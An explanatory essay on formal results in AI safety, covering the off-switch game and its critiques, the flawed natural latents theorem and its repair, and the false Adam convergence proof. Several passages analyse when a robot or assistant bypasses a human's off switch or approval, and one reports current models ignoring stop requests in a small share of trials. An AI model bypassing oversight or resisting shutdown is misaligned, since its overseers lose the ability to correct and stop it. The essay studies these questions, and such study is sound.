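# Formal proofs in AI safety: what makes one succeed, and how far it reaches beyond the page

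## What a formal result consists of, with the off-switch game as an example

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident or through unintended goals. Much of the work is experimental, with researchers training a model and reporting what it did. In a smaller, mathematical part, researchers describe an AI system in abstract terms, state some assumptions and derive a conclusion, for instance that a machine of a certain design will let its operators switch it off. These results have an authority that experiments lack, because a proved theorem stays proved. But they can easily mislead, because the conclusion holds only where the assumptions do, and people rarely include the assumptions in the headline.

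The theorem statement is the exact claim, including all its assumptions. The assumptions, also called premises, are the claims the author starts from without proving, and the derivation is the sequence of steps from them to the conclusion. A derivation is valid if every step follows from what came before, whether or not the premises are true. For example, it is valid to argue that every licensed driver has good eyesight, that Maria holds a licence, and that Maria therefore has good eyesight. But the first premise is false, because eyesight can fail after the driving test, so the argument gives no assurance about Maria. Logicians call a derivation sound if it is valid and its premises are true, and anyone who plans to rely on the conclusion needs a sound derivation.

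A theorem can also be true but useless. Mathematicians call it vacuous when it rules nothing out ("the system will either obey or disobey") or when nothing satisfies its assumptions. For example, "every robot of negative weight obeys its owner" is true because no such robot exists.

Unlike theorems in pure mathematics, theorems about AI also need a bridging assumption, which is the claim that an object in the theorem stands for something in the world. For example, a theorem about "optimal policies" concerns rules for acting that achieve the highest possible score on some measure. To apply it to a trained model, someone has to argue that the model resembles such a policy. That argument usually appears in the introduction or discussion, and the proof does not establish it.

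### The off-switch game

A machine whose job is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it if someone turns it off. A competent machine with almost any goal therefore has a reason to keep people away from its off switch. To address this, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed giving the machine only one goal, to satisfy human wants, and leaving it uncertain what those wants are.

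The off-switch game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait, in which case the human either lets it go ahead, for U, or presses the off switch, for 0. Both players receive the same payoff.

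The theorem assumes that the human is rational, meaning that she lets the action go ahead exactly when U is zero or more. Under this assumption, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and it is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The proof is that a rational human lets good actions through and stops bad ones, so waiting yields the larger of U and 0. Its average over the robot's beliefs is therefore at least the average of U, which is what acting at once yields, and at least 0, which is what switching off yields. When the action might turn out either way, the average is higher than both.

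Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.9 to the action being worth +10 and 0.1 to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Waiting for a rational human is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, since she stops the bad action, so the robot waits. Now suppose the human errs 30% of the time, so she approves the good action with probability 0.7 and the bad one with probability 0.3. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 10 = 6, which is less than 8, so the robot acts without asking.

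| Robot's choice | Value if the human never errs | Value if the human errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 8 | 8 |
| Wait for the human | 9 | 6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The derivation is the same, but the result now depends on how often the human errs. If the human errs with probability e, waiting is worth 9 − 10e, which is less than the 8 from acting at once when e exceeds 10%. A robot that acts at once is wrong 10% of the time, and because the gain and the loss are equal in size, it does better by deferring only if the human is wrong less often than that. If the robot were 99% confident, it would defer only to a human with an error rate under 1%.

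Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also analyse a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and find that the robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty and shrinks with the human's unreliability. A designer cannot simply make the robot more uncertain, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless to them. A follow-up, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, because the particular formulas in the original are typically unrealistic.

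*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) questions a less obvious premise of the theorem, that the robot's beliefs about the human start out correct. In Carey's example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has mistakenly given the robot a formula with a plus sign in place of the minus. A robot with the faulty formula computes a payoff of at least 2 whatever θ is, so no signal from the human gives it a reason to stop. The outcome is therefore −50 in 5% of runs, which makes the human's expected result negative whatever she does. The theorem remains true, but its premise does not hold here. A hard-wired stop command raises the expected result in the same game to 0.9, provided the robot cannot avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey would rather have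 obedience depend on one small verified module than on the correctness of an entire system of beliefs.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a little human unreliability can remove an assistant's reason to ask before acting. A digital assistant considers booking a hotel whose value to its owner could be anything from −10 to 90, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the owner's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, because she misspeaks or deceives herself about what she likes, the assistant does better to book without asking. A defender of the game can reply that a sensible assistant should ignore an unreliable answer, and Neth agrees where the assistant's prior beliefs are reasonable. But the game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human values exactly, and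 now they have to specify the prior beliefs well, which is presumably just as hard. This seems to be the most damaging of the objections, because it applies to a confident machine and an ordinary person even when nothing malfunctions.

A further premise is that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops it. In its main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files, which is equally likely to suit version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code suits, and only the human knows which version the computer runs. Code for 1.0 is worth +3 on 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. Code for 2.0 is worth +5 on 2.0 and −5 on 1.0, which it crashes. If the assistant always waits, a perfectly rational human does best to approve on 2.0 and refuse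 on 1.0, for an average of 1. The best joint plan is for the assistant to run 1.0 code without asking and wait only when it has 2.0 code, for an average of 7/4. The assistant therefore bypasses the human for her own benefit, even though she makes no mistakes. This may not reassure an operator who cannot tell such a case from a harmful one. Garber and colleagues also prove that always waiting remains optimal when the human knows everything the assistant knows, but that giving her more information, if it is still less than that, can make the assistant defer less.

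### Informal and formal proofs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues label their proof a sketch. It is a few lines of ordinary mathematical prose, with gaps left for a reader who knows some probability theory to fill. Most published proofs are informal in this sense, because people write them for other people to check. A formal proof is written in a fixed logical language, and every step applies one of a short list of rules, so a program (a proof assistant such as Lean) can check it.

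Philosophers disagree about how informal proofs relate to formal ones. According to the Standard View, an informal proof is good because someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2026) quotes Jeremy Avigad, one of the view's most prominent defenders, who holds that judging a proof correct amounts to judging that a formal derivation exists. The view is appealing partly because it explains why mathematicians agree so reliably about which proofs work.

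Weatherall and Wolfson, a philosopher of science and a mathematician, hold that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have value. It is not sufficient because a program could produce correct proofs that nobody can follow, or proofs of statements that interest nobody, and mathematicians want to know why a statement is true as well as that it is. The claim that it is not necessary is harder to defend. In a 2024 draft of their paper, Weatherall and Wolfson concede that nobody is likely to produce an accepted proof that resists formalisation in every possible system. They argue instead that no single system serves for all of mathematics, that mathematicians almost never settle a dispute by formalising the disputed proof, and that wrong proofs can be very fruitful. Henri Poincaré's *Analysis Situs* of 1895 founded algebraic topology despite containing many errors.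 One false assertion led him to the Poincaré conjecture, and work on the conjecture earned later mathematicians three Fields Medals and a fourth that was declined. Weatherall and Wolfson compare formal logic's role in mathematics, roughly, to that of an engineer's strain calculations, which show where a bridge's design may be weak but are not the reason the bridge stands.

This position applies only partly to AI safety. Topologists could tolerate Poincaré's errors because of the research they inspired, but an operator who trusts a faulty proof that a machine will stop on command gets no benefit from such research, so for that purpose the proof must be correct. Correctness is still not sufficient, because a computer could check every line of the off-switch theorem without resolving the case of the toddler in the car. The most lasting part of the off-switch paper is arguably its explanation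 that a person's decision to press the switch is evidence about what that person wants, so a machine that is unsure of those wants has something to gain from leaving the switch alone.

### Why some researchers want theorems and others doubt them

Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and correcting it. Researchers who want theorems fear that this won't work for a sufficiently capable AI system, because the failure they would learn from might be irreversible. They want some assurance before the first trial. They also hope for guarantees that still hold for systems larger than any yet tested, and in situations unlike those in the tests.

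Sceptics reply that such guarantees depend on their premises, and that realistic premises, especially about people, are very hard to write down. It is also hard to prove things about large neural networks, and a proof about a simplified model may not apply to the real network. In one hypothetical case, a team uses differential equations to prove that its training process will produce an obedient system. The equations describe smooth change, but real training moves in small jumps, and at one critical point a jump sends training towards a system that is not obedient. A proof checker would not have caught this mismatch between the equations and the real process. Some sceptics conclude that if there seems to be only one attempt, the most useful project is to arrange for more.

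A theorem of the form "if X, then this system is safe" helps only people who are surer of X than they already were of the system's safety. Defenders of theory accept this, but they disagree with sceptics about whether anyone will find an X that is both believable and strong enough to prove something worth having. Neth presents the difficulty as a dilemma between strong assumptions, which yield interesting guarantees that may not apply to real systems, and weak ones, which apply widely but yield little. The dilemma is less severe when a false premise is close enough to the truth. For example, a proof of obedience that assumed Newtonian physics would still be decent evidence about a machine in a quantum world.

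Few theorists propose to prove a finished system safe from first principles. Some alignment theorists have proposed a route that starts with purely theoretical models and moves on to models that combine theory with experiment, as physicists and engineers do when they fit the constants in their equations to measurements. In the next stage, engineering, engineers track every difference between model and reality and make sure that it stays small or does not matter. Many kinds of testing follow, including formal verification, and a failure at any stage sends people back to an earlier one. The off-switch game belongs at the start of this route. Moving it along would mean measuring, for instance, how often human overseers approve actions that they would reject on reflection. That measurement would matter a good deal, because the acceptable rate is 10% in the worked example above and near 1% in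 Neth's.

The more recent *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey meant to bring mathematicians into the field, concentrates on what can go wrong before anybody proves anything. It divides the making of an AI system into five stages: defining the behaviour people want, measuring it, training for it, testing and deploying. Its example is an AI tool that proves inequalities for working mathematicians. If the behaviour is poorly defined, a user may get a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the one she meant. If it is poorly measured, the tool may score well on a benchmark full of short template problems when she needs one hard lemma. The tool may also break on boundary cases such as division by zero because the training examples seldom included them, and it may pass its final test only because the test problems reuse the same tricks as the training problems.

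Each of these gaps can occur even when every proof the tool produces is correct. Levine also gives the more familiar example of a company that wants its recommendation system to benefit users but leaves "benefit" undefined and measures time on the platform. Content that makes people angry or addicted then scores well. The early stages matter more as AI systems do more of the proving, because once derivations are easy to produce, most of the remaining ways to go wrong are in the statement and the premises.

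### Four questions for any formal result

The off-switch theorem covers a single decision involving a human who never errs and a robot with correct beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude more broadly that an appropriate level of uncertainty about objectives leads to safer designs, and they say they believe this insight generalises beyond their simple model. Stuart Russell, a co-author, went further and, as Neth reports, took the result to be an important step towards "provably beneficial AI". The theorem supports the paper's broader conclusion much better than it supports Russell's claim.

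Almost every step in the off-switch game's proofs follows, but the 2016 text has an error in its formula for a robot that is certain what the action is worth. The formula has two cases, one for good actions and one for bad, and they are printed the wrong way round. As printed, the formula contradicts the corollary it is meant to prove. With the cases corrected, the corollary holds: a robot with no uncertainty has a reason to bypass a human unless that human is perfectly rational.

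The premises may not be true of real systems. Besides the problems of human error and private information already discussed, the result assumes that asking the human has no downside, but in practice it takes time. The bridging assumption is even more doubtful. Neth accepts for the sake of argument that AI agents follow decision rules such as maximising expected utility, but points out that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule.

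*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted seven current models in the middle of tasks with requests to stop, and found overall rates of non-compliance between 0.8% and 3.6%, depending on the setting. These figures aren't evidence for or against the theorem, because the models were ordinary language models and not robots of the game's design.

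## The natural latents theorem: a wrong step found by a counterexample

The off-switch theorem has doubtful premises, but its derivation holds apart from a misprint. The natural latents theorem, published in August 2025, had an error in its derivation. Its authors had tested it numerically, and the next day they published a second theorem that depended on it. Two readers found a counterexample about eight weeks later.

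The theorem is part of a research programme by the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell on when one agent's internal concepts can be translated into another's. An AI system might predict the world very well using concepts that match no human ones, and its operators could then neither read its plans nor describe a goal to it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) trace this difficulty to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who pointed out that two models can make exactly the same predictions with entirely different internal parts. Yet in practice concepts seem to converge: babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and separately trained neural networks seem to arrive at similar internal representations. Wentworth and Lorell want to know what would guarantee this convergence.

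### Concepts that translate

Alice and Bob have each built a probabilistic model of the same observations, which come in two parts, X₁ and X₂. Their models also contain latent variables, which are quantities that nobody observes directly but that help explain the observations. For example, the unknown bias of a die is a latent variable that affects its rolls.

A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if, once you know it, learning one gives you no more information about the other. If you know a die's bias, for example, one batch of rolls doesn't help you predict the next. A latent is redundant if you can work it out from either part alone, as you can work out a red bicycle's colour from any small patch of it in a photograph. A natural latent meets both conditions. The usual example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can measure it in either half of the container, and once you know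 it, the detailed motions in one half don't help you predict those in the other.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Being natural is sufficient because anything X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's latent, and that includes a latent Alice can read off either X₁ or X₂ alone. It is also necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂, as both trivially mediate. If Alice's latent is a function of each of these, she can read it off either one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

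Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the error on each condition. The error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the actual distribution and the nearest distribution that satisfies the condition exactly. For two distributions P and Q, the KL divergence is the sum, over all outcomes, of P × log(P/Q). This is the average extra surprise of someone who expects Q when the outcomes follow P. It is zero when P and Q are identical. If a coin is fair and you believe it lands heads a quarter of the time, the divergence is about 0.21 bits per toss. The divergence grows without limit if Q's probability for some outcome shrinks towards zero while P's stays the same.

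### The 9ε claim

Many latents are redundant only in a looser sense: X₁ and X₂ carry the same information about the latent, but neither settles it. One example is the temperature of the gas together with the result of a hidden coin toss. Both halves of the gas give the same information about this pair, and neither reveals the toss. Wentworth and Lorell call the looser kind of latent stochastic and the strict kind deterministic. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but the guarantees for them are weaker and messier. Wentworth and Lorell therefore wanted to show that wherever a good stochastic latent exists, a nearly as good deterministic one does too, and in April 2025 they offered $500 for an answer.

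Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, gave what they believed was the first half of a proof. They start with a latent Λ for which X₁ adds at most ε to what X₂ reveals about Λ, and vice versa. They then replace Λ with Λ′, drawn using only X₂ and the probabilities it gives for Λ. By construction, X₁ adds nothing to what X₂ reveals about Λ′. The theorem stated that X₂ adds at most 9ε to what X₁ reveals about Λ′. This sounds right because if both parts carry nearly the same information about Λ, it should hardly matter which one is used to draw Λ′.

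The proof first replaces Λ with a variable that equals Λ with small probability p and otherwise takes a fixed dummy value. This multiplies every error in the theorem by p, so a bound that holds whenever the errors are tiny must hold for errors of any size. For tiny errors, the proof replaces the KL divergence with twice the squared Hellinger distance, 2Σ(√P − √Q)². The sum is the ordinary squared distance between two lists of square roots, so school geometry applies. The conditions in the theorem give three steps, each at most √(ε/2) long, from the distribution of Λ′ given X₂ to the distribution of Λ′ given X₁. The distance between the two is therefore at most 3√(ε/2), and twice the square of that is 9ε.

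### The wrong step

The proof replaces KL divergence with Hellinger distance using a Taylor expansion, which writes a function as a sum of rising powers of some quantity. If the quantity is small, its higher powers are negligible and you can drop them. Here the quantity is the difference between √P and √Q, divided by √P, which is small only if the ratio of Q to P is close to 1. Wentworth and Lorell kept the terms up to second order, reasoning that when the divergence is tiny, √P and √Q must be very close. They are close, but this doesn't guarantee that the ratio is close to 1.

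Suppose P gives some outcome a probability of z and Q gives it 4z, and both put the remaining probability on a second outcome. As z shrinks, the difference between z and 4z approaches zero, but Q's probability is still four times P's.

| z | Gap between the probabilities | KL divergence (natural logs) | Second-order approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.0166 | 0.0205 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.000161 | 0.000200 |
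| 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.00000161 | 0.00000200 |

The approximation is 23 or 24% too high in every row, however small z becomes. If Q's probability were 1.1z, the error would be less than 2%. The approximation can also be too low, which is worse for anyone trying to prove an upper bound. If Q gives the outcome a millionth of P's probability, the true divergence is about 12.8z and the approximation is 2z. The gap grows without limit as the ratio becomes more extreme.

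The neglected terms do go to zero, because P multiplies the whole expansion, so Wentworth and Lorell at first doubted that the problem was fatal. But the terms the proof keeps go to zero at the same rate. In the example with 4z, the proof keeps 2z and drops about −0.39z, and making z smaller does not change the proportion. The shrinking trick doesn't help, because it multiplies both probabilities by p and leaves their ratio unchanged. The trick is valid, and the expansion is valid for distributions close in ratio, but the proof wrongly relies on the trick to produce such distributions.

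Besides having a gap in its proof, the theorem is false, as a small example shows. Let Λ be whether a building is on fire. The kitchen alarm, X₁, rings exactly when there is a fire. The hall alarm, X₂, rings at every fire and equally often by mistake, so a fire and a false alarm each have probability b. The kitchen alarm determines Λ, so the hall alarm adds no information about it. When the hall alarm rings, which happens with probability 2b, it leaves one bit of uncertainty about Λ. So ε is 2b bits, and the theorem bounds the resampled latent's error by 18b bits.

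Now make Λ′ from the hall alarm alone: if it is silent, Λ′ is "no fire", and if it rings, toss a coin. Sometimes the hall alarm rings by mistake and the coin comes up "fire". Someone who hears only the silent kitchen alarm gives that result a probability of about b/2, while someone who also hears the hall alarm gives it 1/2. The ratio between the two is 1/b, so the rarer fires are, the further apart these people's estimates become. For small b the error comes to about (b/2) × (log₂(1/b) + 0.44) bits. This is 2.6 times ε if fires have a probability of one in a thousand, 5.1 times at one in a million and 10.1 times at one in a trillion. The bound of 9 fails once b falls below roughly one in 50 billion, and the ratio then keeps rising for ever. (The theorem also assumes that no combination of values is strictly impossible, but giving the impossible ones a negligible probability barely changes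 these figures.)

### How two readers found it

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen write in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that they had planned to try for the $500 as part of a project with the research group Dovetail. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof just before they started, so they decided to work through it and improve the constant instead. Gillen had already commented under the resampling proof that the shrinking trick felt like magic and made him "kinda suspicious", but that everything else made sense to him. The trick turned out to be fine, and the faulty step was among the parts he had accepted.

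Harwood and Gillen found the counterexample before they found the mistake. They were looking for numerical evidence that a bound tighter than 9 was possible, and their search returned a case with a ratio above 10. Gillen was convinced that this was a numerical error and spent a full day looking for it in his code. By then the two had read the proof carefully and felt confident of every step. They recomputed the case with software that does algebra to any precision, and the ratio stayed above 10. They then went back to the proof and found the expansion. They estimate that they spent about 20 hours reading before they found the flaw, and several days afterwards understanding and verifying it. With Lorell's help, they strengthened the counterexamples until the error was unbounded. They also found a bug in the algebra software that occasionally caused problems, so they switched to another program.

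Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar counterexamples before they published, with almost all the probability on one outcome, and they too had attributed them to numerical error. That was a reasonable guess, since ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits, and one of the cases they later used to confirm the refutation contains probabilities of 10⁻⁹⁰ and 10⁻⁹¹. The searches they trusted seemed to support the theorem. Their plot of the worst errors an optimiser could find suggested a true bound of about 8ε, and they expected a better proof to bring it down to 4ε. Such a search can easily miss the violations because, as in the fire example, the ratio may pass 9 only at probabilities that an optimiser rarely tries and a careful programmer distrusts.

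The checking took place in the comments on a public forum, without a journal referee, and Wentworth and Lorell quickly accepted the result. They posted updates as they examined the counterexample, and soon estimated a more than 80% chance that a large part of their theory had a fatal flaw.

The error also affected work that relied on the theorem. The day after publishing it, the two had posted *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which used resampling to prove the result they wanted. They expected it to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward". Two weeks later they rewrote their main paper to use only deterministic latents, which the new theorem seemed to permit without loss of generality. An update in the preface to the online version of *Natural Latents* now says that the proof had a fatal flaw. The translation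 theorem for Alice and Bob survives because its proof does not use resampling, but the paper lost its justification for claiming that a deterministic latent exists whenever a stochastic one does.

### A different measure, then a different proof

At the end of October 2025, Lorell published a repair that measures error by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the KL divergences from each of the two distributions to their average. Each outcome has at least half the probability under the average that it has under either distribution, so the extreme ratios behind the counterexample cannot arise. The square root of this divergence is also a true distance, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. The geometric part of the old proof therefore works without a Taylor expansion.

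Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the two redundancy errors and ε₃ the mediation error. Resampling from X₁ brings the first error to zero, the second to at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₂)² and the third to at most (2√ε₁ + √ε₃)². Each new error is at most 5(ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃). When the original errors all equal ε, both squared bounds equal 9ε, the same constant as in the failed theorem. In the fire example, the new error by this measure is about 0.9 times the old one, however rare fires are.

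Lorell was not sure that the rest of the theory should switch to this measure. KL divergence has a clear meaning, and the conditions for deterministic latents reduce neatly to statements about entropy, which measures the uncertainty left in a variable. Jensen–Shannon divergence looked more ad hoc to him, and he wanted a better reason for choosing it than that it made the proof work. Jensen–Shannon divergence also never exceeds one bit, so it penalises a model only modestly for being almost certain there is no fire when there is one. Someone who wants to translate an AI system's concepts to catch rare disasters might prefer KL divergence, which penalises this error heavily.

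With KL divergence, the larger question of whether a good stochastic latent implies a good deterministic one was open again. Harwood and Gillen kept working on it and came to believe the answer was yes. For pairs of yes/no variables, the total error of the best deterministic latent was never more than about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one, and a long search over three-valued variables gave about 1.79. They came close to a proof for the special case of yes/no variables that are each split 50–50.

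They planned to prove the general case by showing that the stochastic error is always at least a fixed fraction of the error of some very simple deterministic latents, such as a constant or a copy of X₁. A commenter showed that this wouldn't work with another counterexample, in which two strings of 2k random bits agree on the first k and are independent on the rest. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, but each of the simple latents has an error of k bits.

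In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell published a proof that the answer is yes. The proof, which Lean has checked, shows that for any stochastic latent, some deterministic latent has at most 1771 times its total error. Others have since reduced the constant to 96 and extended the result to more than two observables. The smallest constant that works is at least 1.948, so the numerical searches that stopped near 1.82 had again missed the worst cases.

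The proof settles the question of principle, but such large constants limit its use. For two yes/no variables, a constant latent never has a total error above one bit. With the constant at 1771, the theorem is therefore vacuous for such variables unless the stochastic error is below about 0.0006 bits, and at 96 the threshold is about 0.01 bits. Lorell did not write the argument in prose because he considered it unfit for human readers, and he hopes for a simpler one. Weatherall and Wolfson describe a similar situation, in which a proof is correct but mathematicians still don't understand why the statement is true. The 9ε theorem remains false, and the new proof establishes the larger result without it.

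One participant hoped for a neater version of the theorem, in which the deterministic latent must have exactly the same mediation error as the stochastic one. A language model found a counterexample built from a random bit and a noisy copy of that bit.

### The reviews of 2023

Outsiders had already examined Wentworth's mathematics in 2023, when Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of his earlier work on natural abstraction. This is the hypothesis that many different minds in the same world will settle on much the same concepts. Wentworth had stated most of his definitions and theorems informally, which they found made it easy to confuse what he had proved with what he conjectured. They separated the programme into claims and wrote proper proofs for two of its main results.

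Chan proved the telephone theorem, which concerns a chain of variables where each depends only on the one before, like a message passed down a line of people. Information about the first variable cannot increase along the chain, so the amount levels off. Far down the chain, the remaining information passes on almost perfectly, and the theorem identifies it with a summary that converges to a limit. Lang proved a generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. It shows that if a short summary of a large, sparsely connected system captures everything relevant to its parameters, most of the system's distribution has a simple standard form.

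Other claims had less support. The reviewers could only sketch the argument that the telephone theorem's summaries depend solely on redundant information, and they were not certain it could be made rigorous. Wentworth told them that the proof he had hoped would link redundancy to the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois result was wrong. The reviewers also objected that the definitions depended on the choice of variables, that the theorems concerned infinite limits although real abstractions are finite, and that hardly any experiments had tested what was supposed to be an empirical hypothesis.

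Wentworth accepted much of this, including that he had been overexcited about one claim and that the finite case mattered. He defended his informality by saying that it is a mistake to formalise an idea before finding the right formalism, and he thought that academic habits reward work that is easy to defend over work that finds the truth quickly. He disagreed about the choice of variables, arguing that physical influence is local and so gives any observer a strongly preferred way of dividing up the world. The reviewers were not persuaded, because a physicist may sensibly describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which is not a local description. They also thought that more precision would have helped Wentworth reach true results faster. The events of 2025 only partly support this, since he and Lorell were writing complete proofs by then and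 one of those proofs contained the error.

Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, wrote a separate, blunter review. He shared the hope behind the programme but thought its technical results were oversold. In one discussion, he used an example with two traders to test Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents. Alice blocks a deal that would cost her $1 and gain Bob $3, and Bob blocks the reverse deal, although the two deals together would leave each of them $2 better off. Soares argued that capable traders would accept both deals and settle up between themselves, and Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation.

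He could not reduce the work on abstraction in the same way. He accepted that the main theorem he examined was true, but it applied only to an infinite collection of variables, and he could not find a version that worked well for a finite one. He wanted the theory to explain concepts such as "window", and there are only finitely many windows.

Natural latents were in part an answer to this complaint. *Natural Latents: The Math*, which introduced them, describes the handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing. The theorems now apply to finite collections of variables with measurable errors, so their usefulness depends on constants like the 9 that failed and the 96 that replaced it. The dispute over the choice of variables remains, because Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂. The theorem gives no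 guarantee for two minds that don't agree on this.

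## Peer review: the false convergence proof for Adam and the vetting of alignment papers

Referees can miss false theorems, so peer review might not have caught the error in the natural latents theorem, which no referee read before it was posted. The best-known case in machine learning concerns Adam, a method for training neural networks that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba presented in 2015 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a refereed conference. Their paper, *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014), contains a false theorem about how well the method converges, and about three years passed before anyone published a counterexample. Adam was widely used despite the error. The paper now has nearly 250,000 citations, according to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026), and developers have used Adam or a close variant to train GPT-3, Llama 2 and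 DeepSeek-V3.

### What the theorem claimed

Training a network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network does on a batch of examples. The gradient, g, is the slope of the loss as a parameter changes. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter downhill in proportion to its slope. Adam also keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for recent gradients and v for their squares. At every step it makes three updates:

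- m becomes β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v becomes β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- the parameter x becomes x − αm/√v

Here α is the step size, and β₁ and β₂ are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how slowly the averages forget. Kingma and Ba recommend 0.9 and 0.999. Dividing by √v gives larger steps to parameters whose gradients are usually small. (Working versions also add a tiny constant to √v and correct for both averages starting at zero, but neither changes the story.)

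The theorem concerns a repeated game in which the method picks a point at each step and then incurs a loss, given by a function revealed only afterwards. The functions may differ from step to step, but all are convex, so they have no separate dips to get stuck in. The method's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single point, chosen in hindsight. Kingma and Ba claimed that if the gradients and the distances between points stay bounded, and α shrinks in proportion to 1/√t at step t, the regret after T steps grows no faster than √T. The average regret per step would then shrink to zero, so in the long run Adam would do as well as the best fixed point.

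### The false step

In 2018, Google researchers Reddi, Kale and Kumar found the mistake, which they explain in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019, revised). Adam's convergence proof bounds the regret by a sum in which each term is a squared distance from the best point, multiplied by the change in √v/α since the previous step. It then replaces every squared distance with the largest possible one. Every change now has the same factor, so the changes add up to the last value of √v/α minus the first, which is easy to bound.

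Replacing each squared distance with the largest possible one is valid only if √v/α never falls. Suppose √v/α rises by 3 and then falls by 2, the squared distances are 4 and 1, and the largest possible squared distance is 4. The true sum is 3 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 10. The proof would replace both squared distances with 4, get 3 × 4 − 2 × 4 = 4, and wrongly treat 4 as an upper bound on 10.

In plain gradient descent, √v/α cannot fall, because there is no v and α only shrinks. It also cannot fall in AdaGrad, an older method that gives all past squared gradients equal weight. Adam gives older ones less weight, so v drops soon after a large gradient has passed, and √v/α drops with it.

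### The counterexample

A theorem can be true even if its proof contains a false step, so Reddi and colleagues also built a counterexample. The parameter x must stay between −1 and 1. In one version, the loss is 3x on every third step and −x on the two steps in between. Three consecutive losses add up to x, so the best constant choice is x = −1. Adam runs with β₁ = 0, which makes m equal to the current gradient, and β₂ = 1/10.

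After a few rounds, v settles into a repeating pattern. The table gives the movement of x at each step, in multiples of the step size.

| Step in the cycle | Gradient | v | Move under gradient descent | Move under Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 8.21 | −3 | −1.05 |
| Second | −1 | 1.72 | +1 | +0.76 |
| Third | −1 | 1.07 | +1 | +0.97 |
| Whole cycle | | | −1 | +0.68 |

Gradient descent correctly moves towards −1. Adam divides the gradient of 3 by almost 3, so its one step to the left is hardly longer than either of its two steps to the right, and x drifts to +1, the worst point in the interval. The three losses add up to 1 there and to −1 at −1. Adam's total loss in every cycle is therefore at least 2 higher than the best point's, and its average regret never falls below 2/3. The table also shows the faulty step, since √v falls from 2.86 to 1.31 between the first step and the second.

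Hardly anyone would set β₂ to 0.1. With the recommended settings, v barely changes within a cycle, and the same losses move Adam in the right direction by about half a step size per cycle. But Reddi and colleagues prove that for any fixed settings with β₁ less than √β₂, which includes the recommended ones, Adam fails on some sequence of convex losses. They construct such a sequence by making the large gradients rarer and larger. In one simulation the loss was 1010x once every 101 steps and −10x otherwise, and Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 again ended up at +1. This resembles a problem practitioners had already noticed, where a few batches give large, informative gradients but their influence on Adam's updates fades too quickly.

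Heilman and Mohanty, at the University of Southern California, have since removed the condition on β₁ and β₂. Their losses have slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1 in rotation, and for any fixed settings Adam drifts to the wrong end if δ is small enough. Several variants, including AdamW and Muon, fail on the same example. With the recommended settings, though, δ has to be below about 0.00005 for Adam to fail, and the average regret, 2δ/3, is then less than 0.00004, which is too small to notice during a training run.

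### Why Adam kept working

Kingma and Ba pointed out that their analysis does not apply to non-convex problems. Training a neural network is a non-convex problem, so even a correct proof would not have covered Adam's main use. People were persuaded by the experiments, in which Adam trained image classifiers and other networks at least as fast as its rivals.

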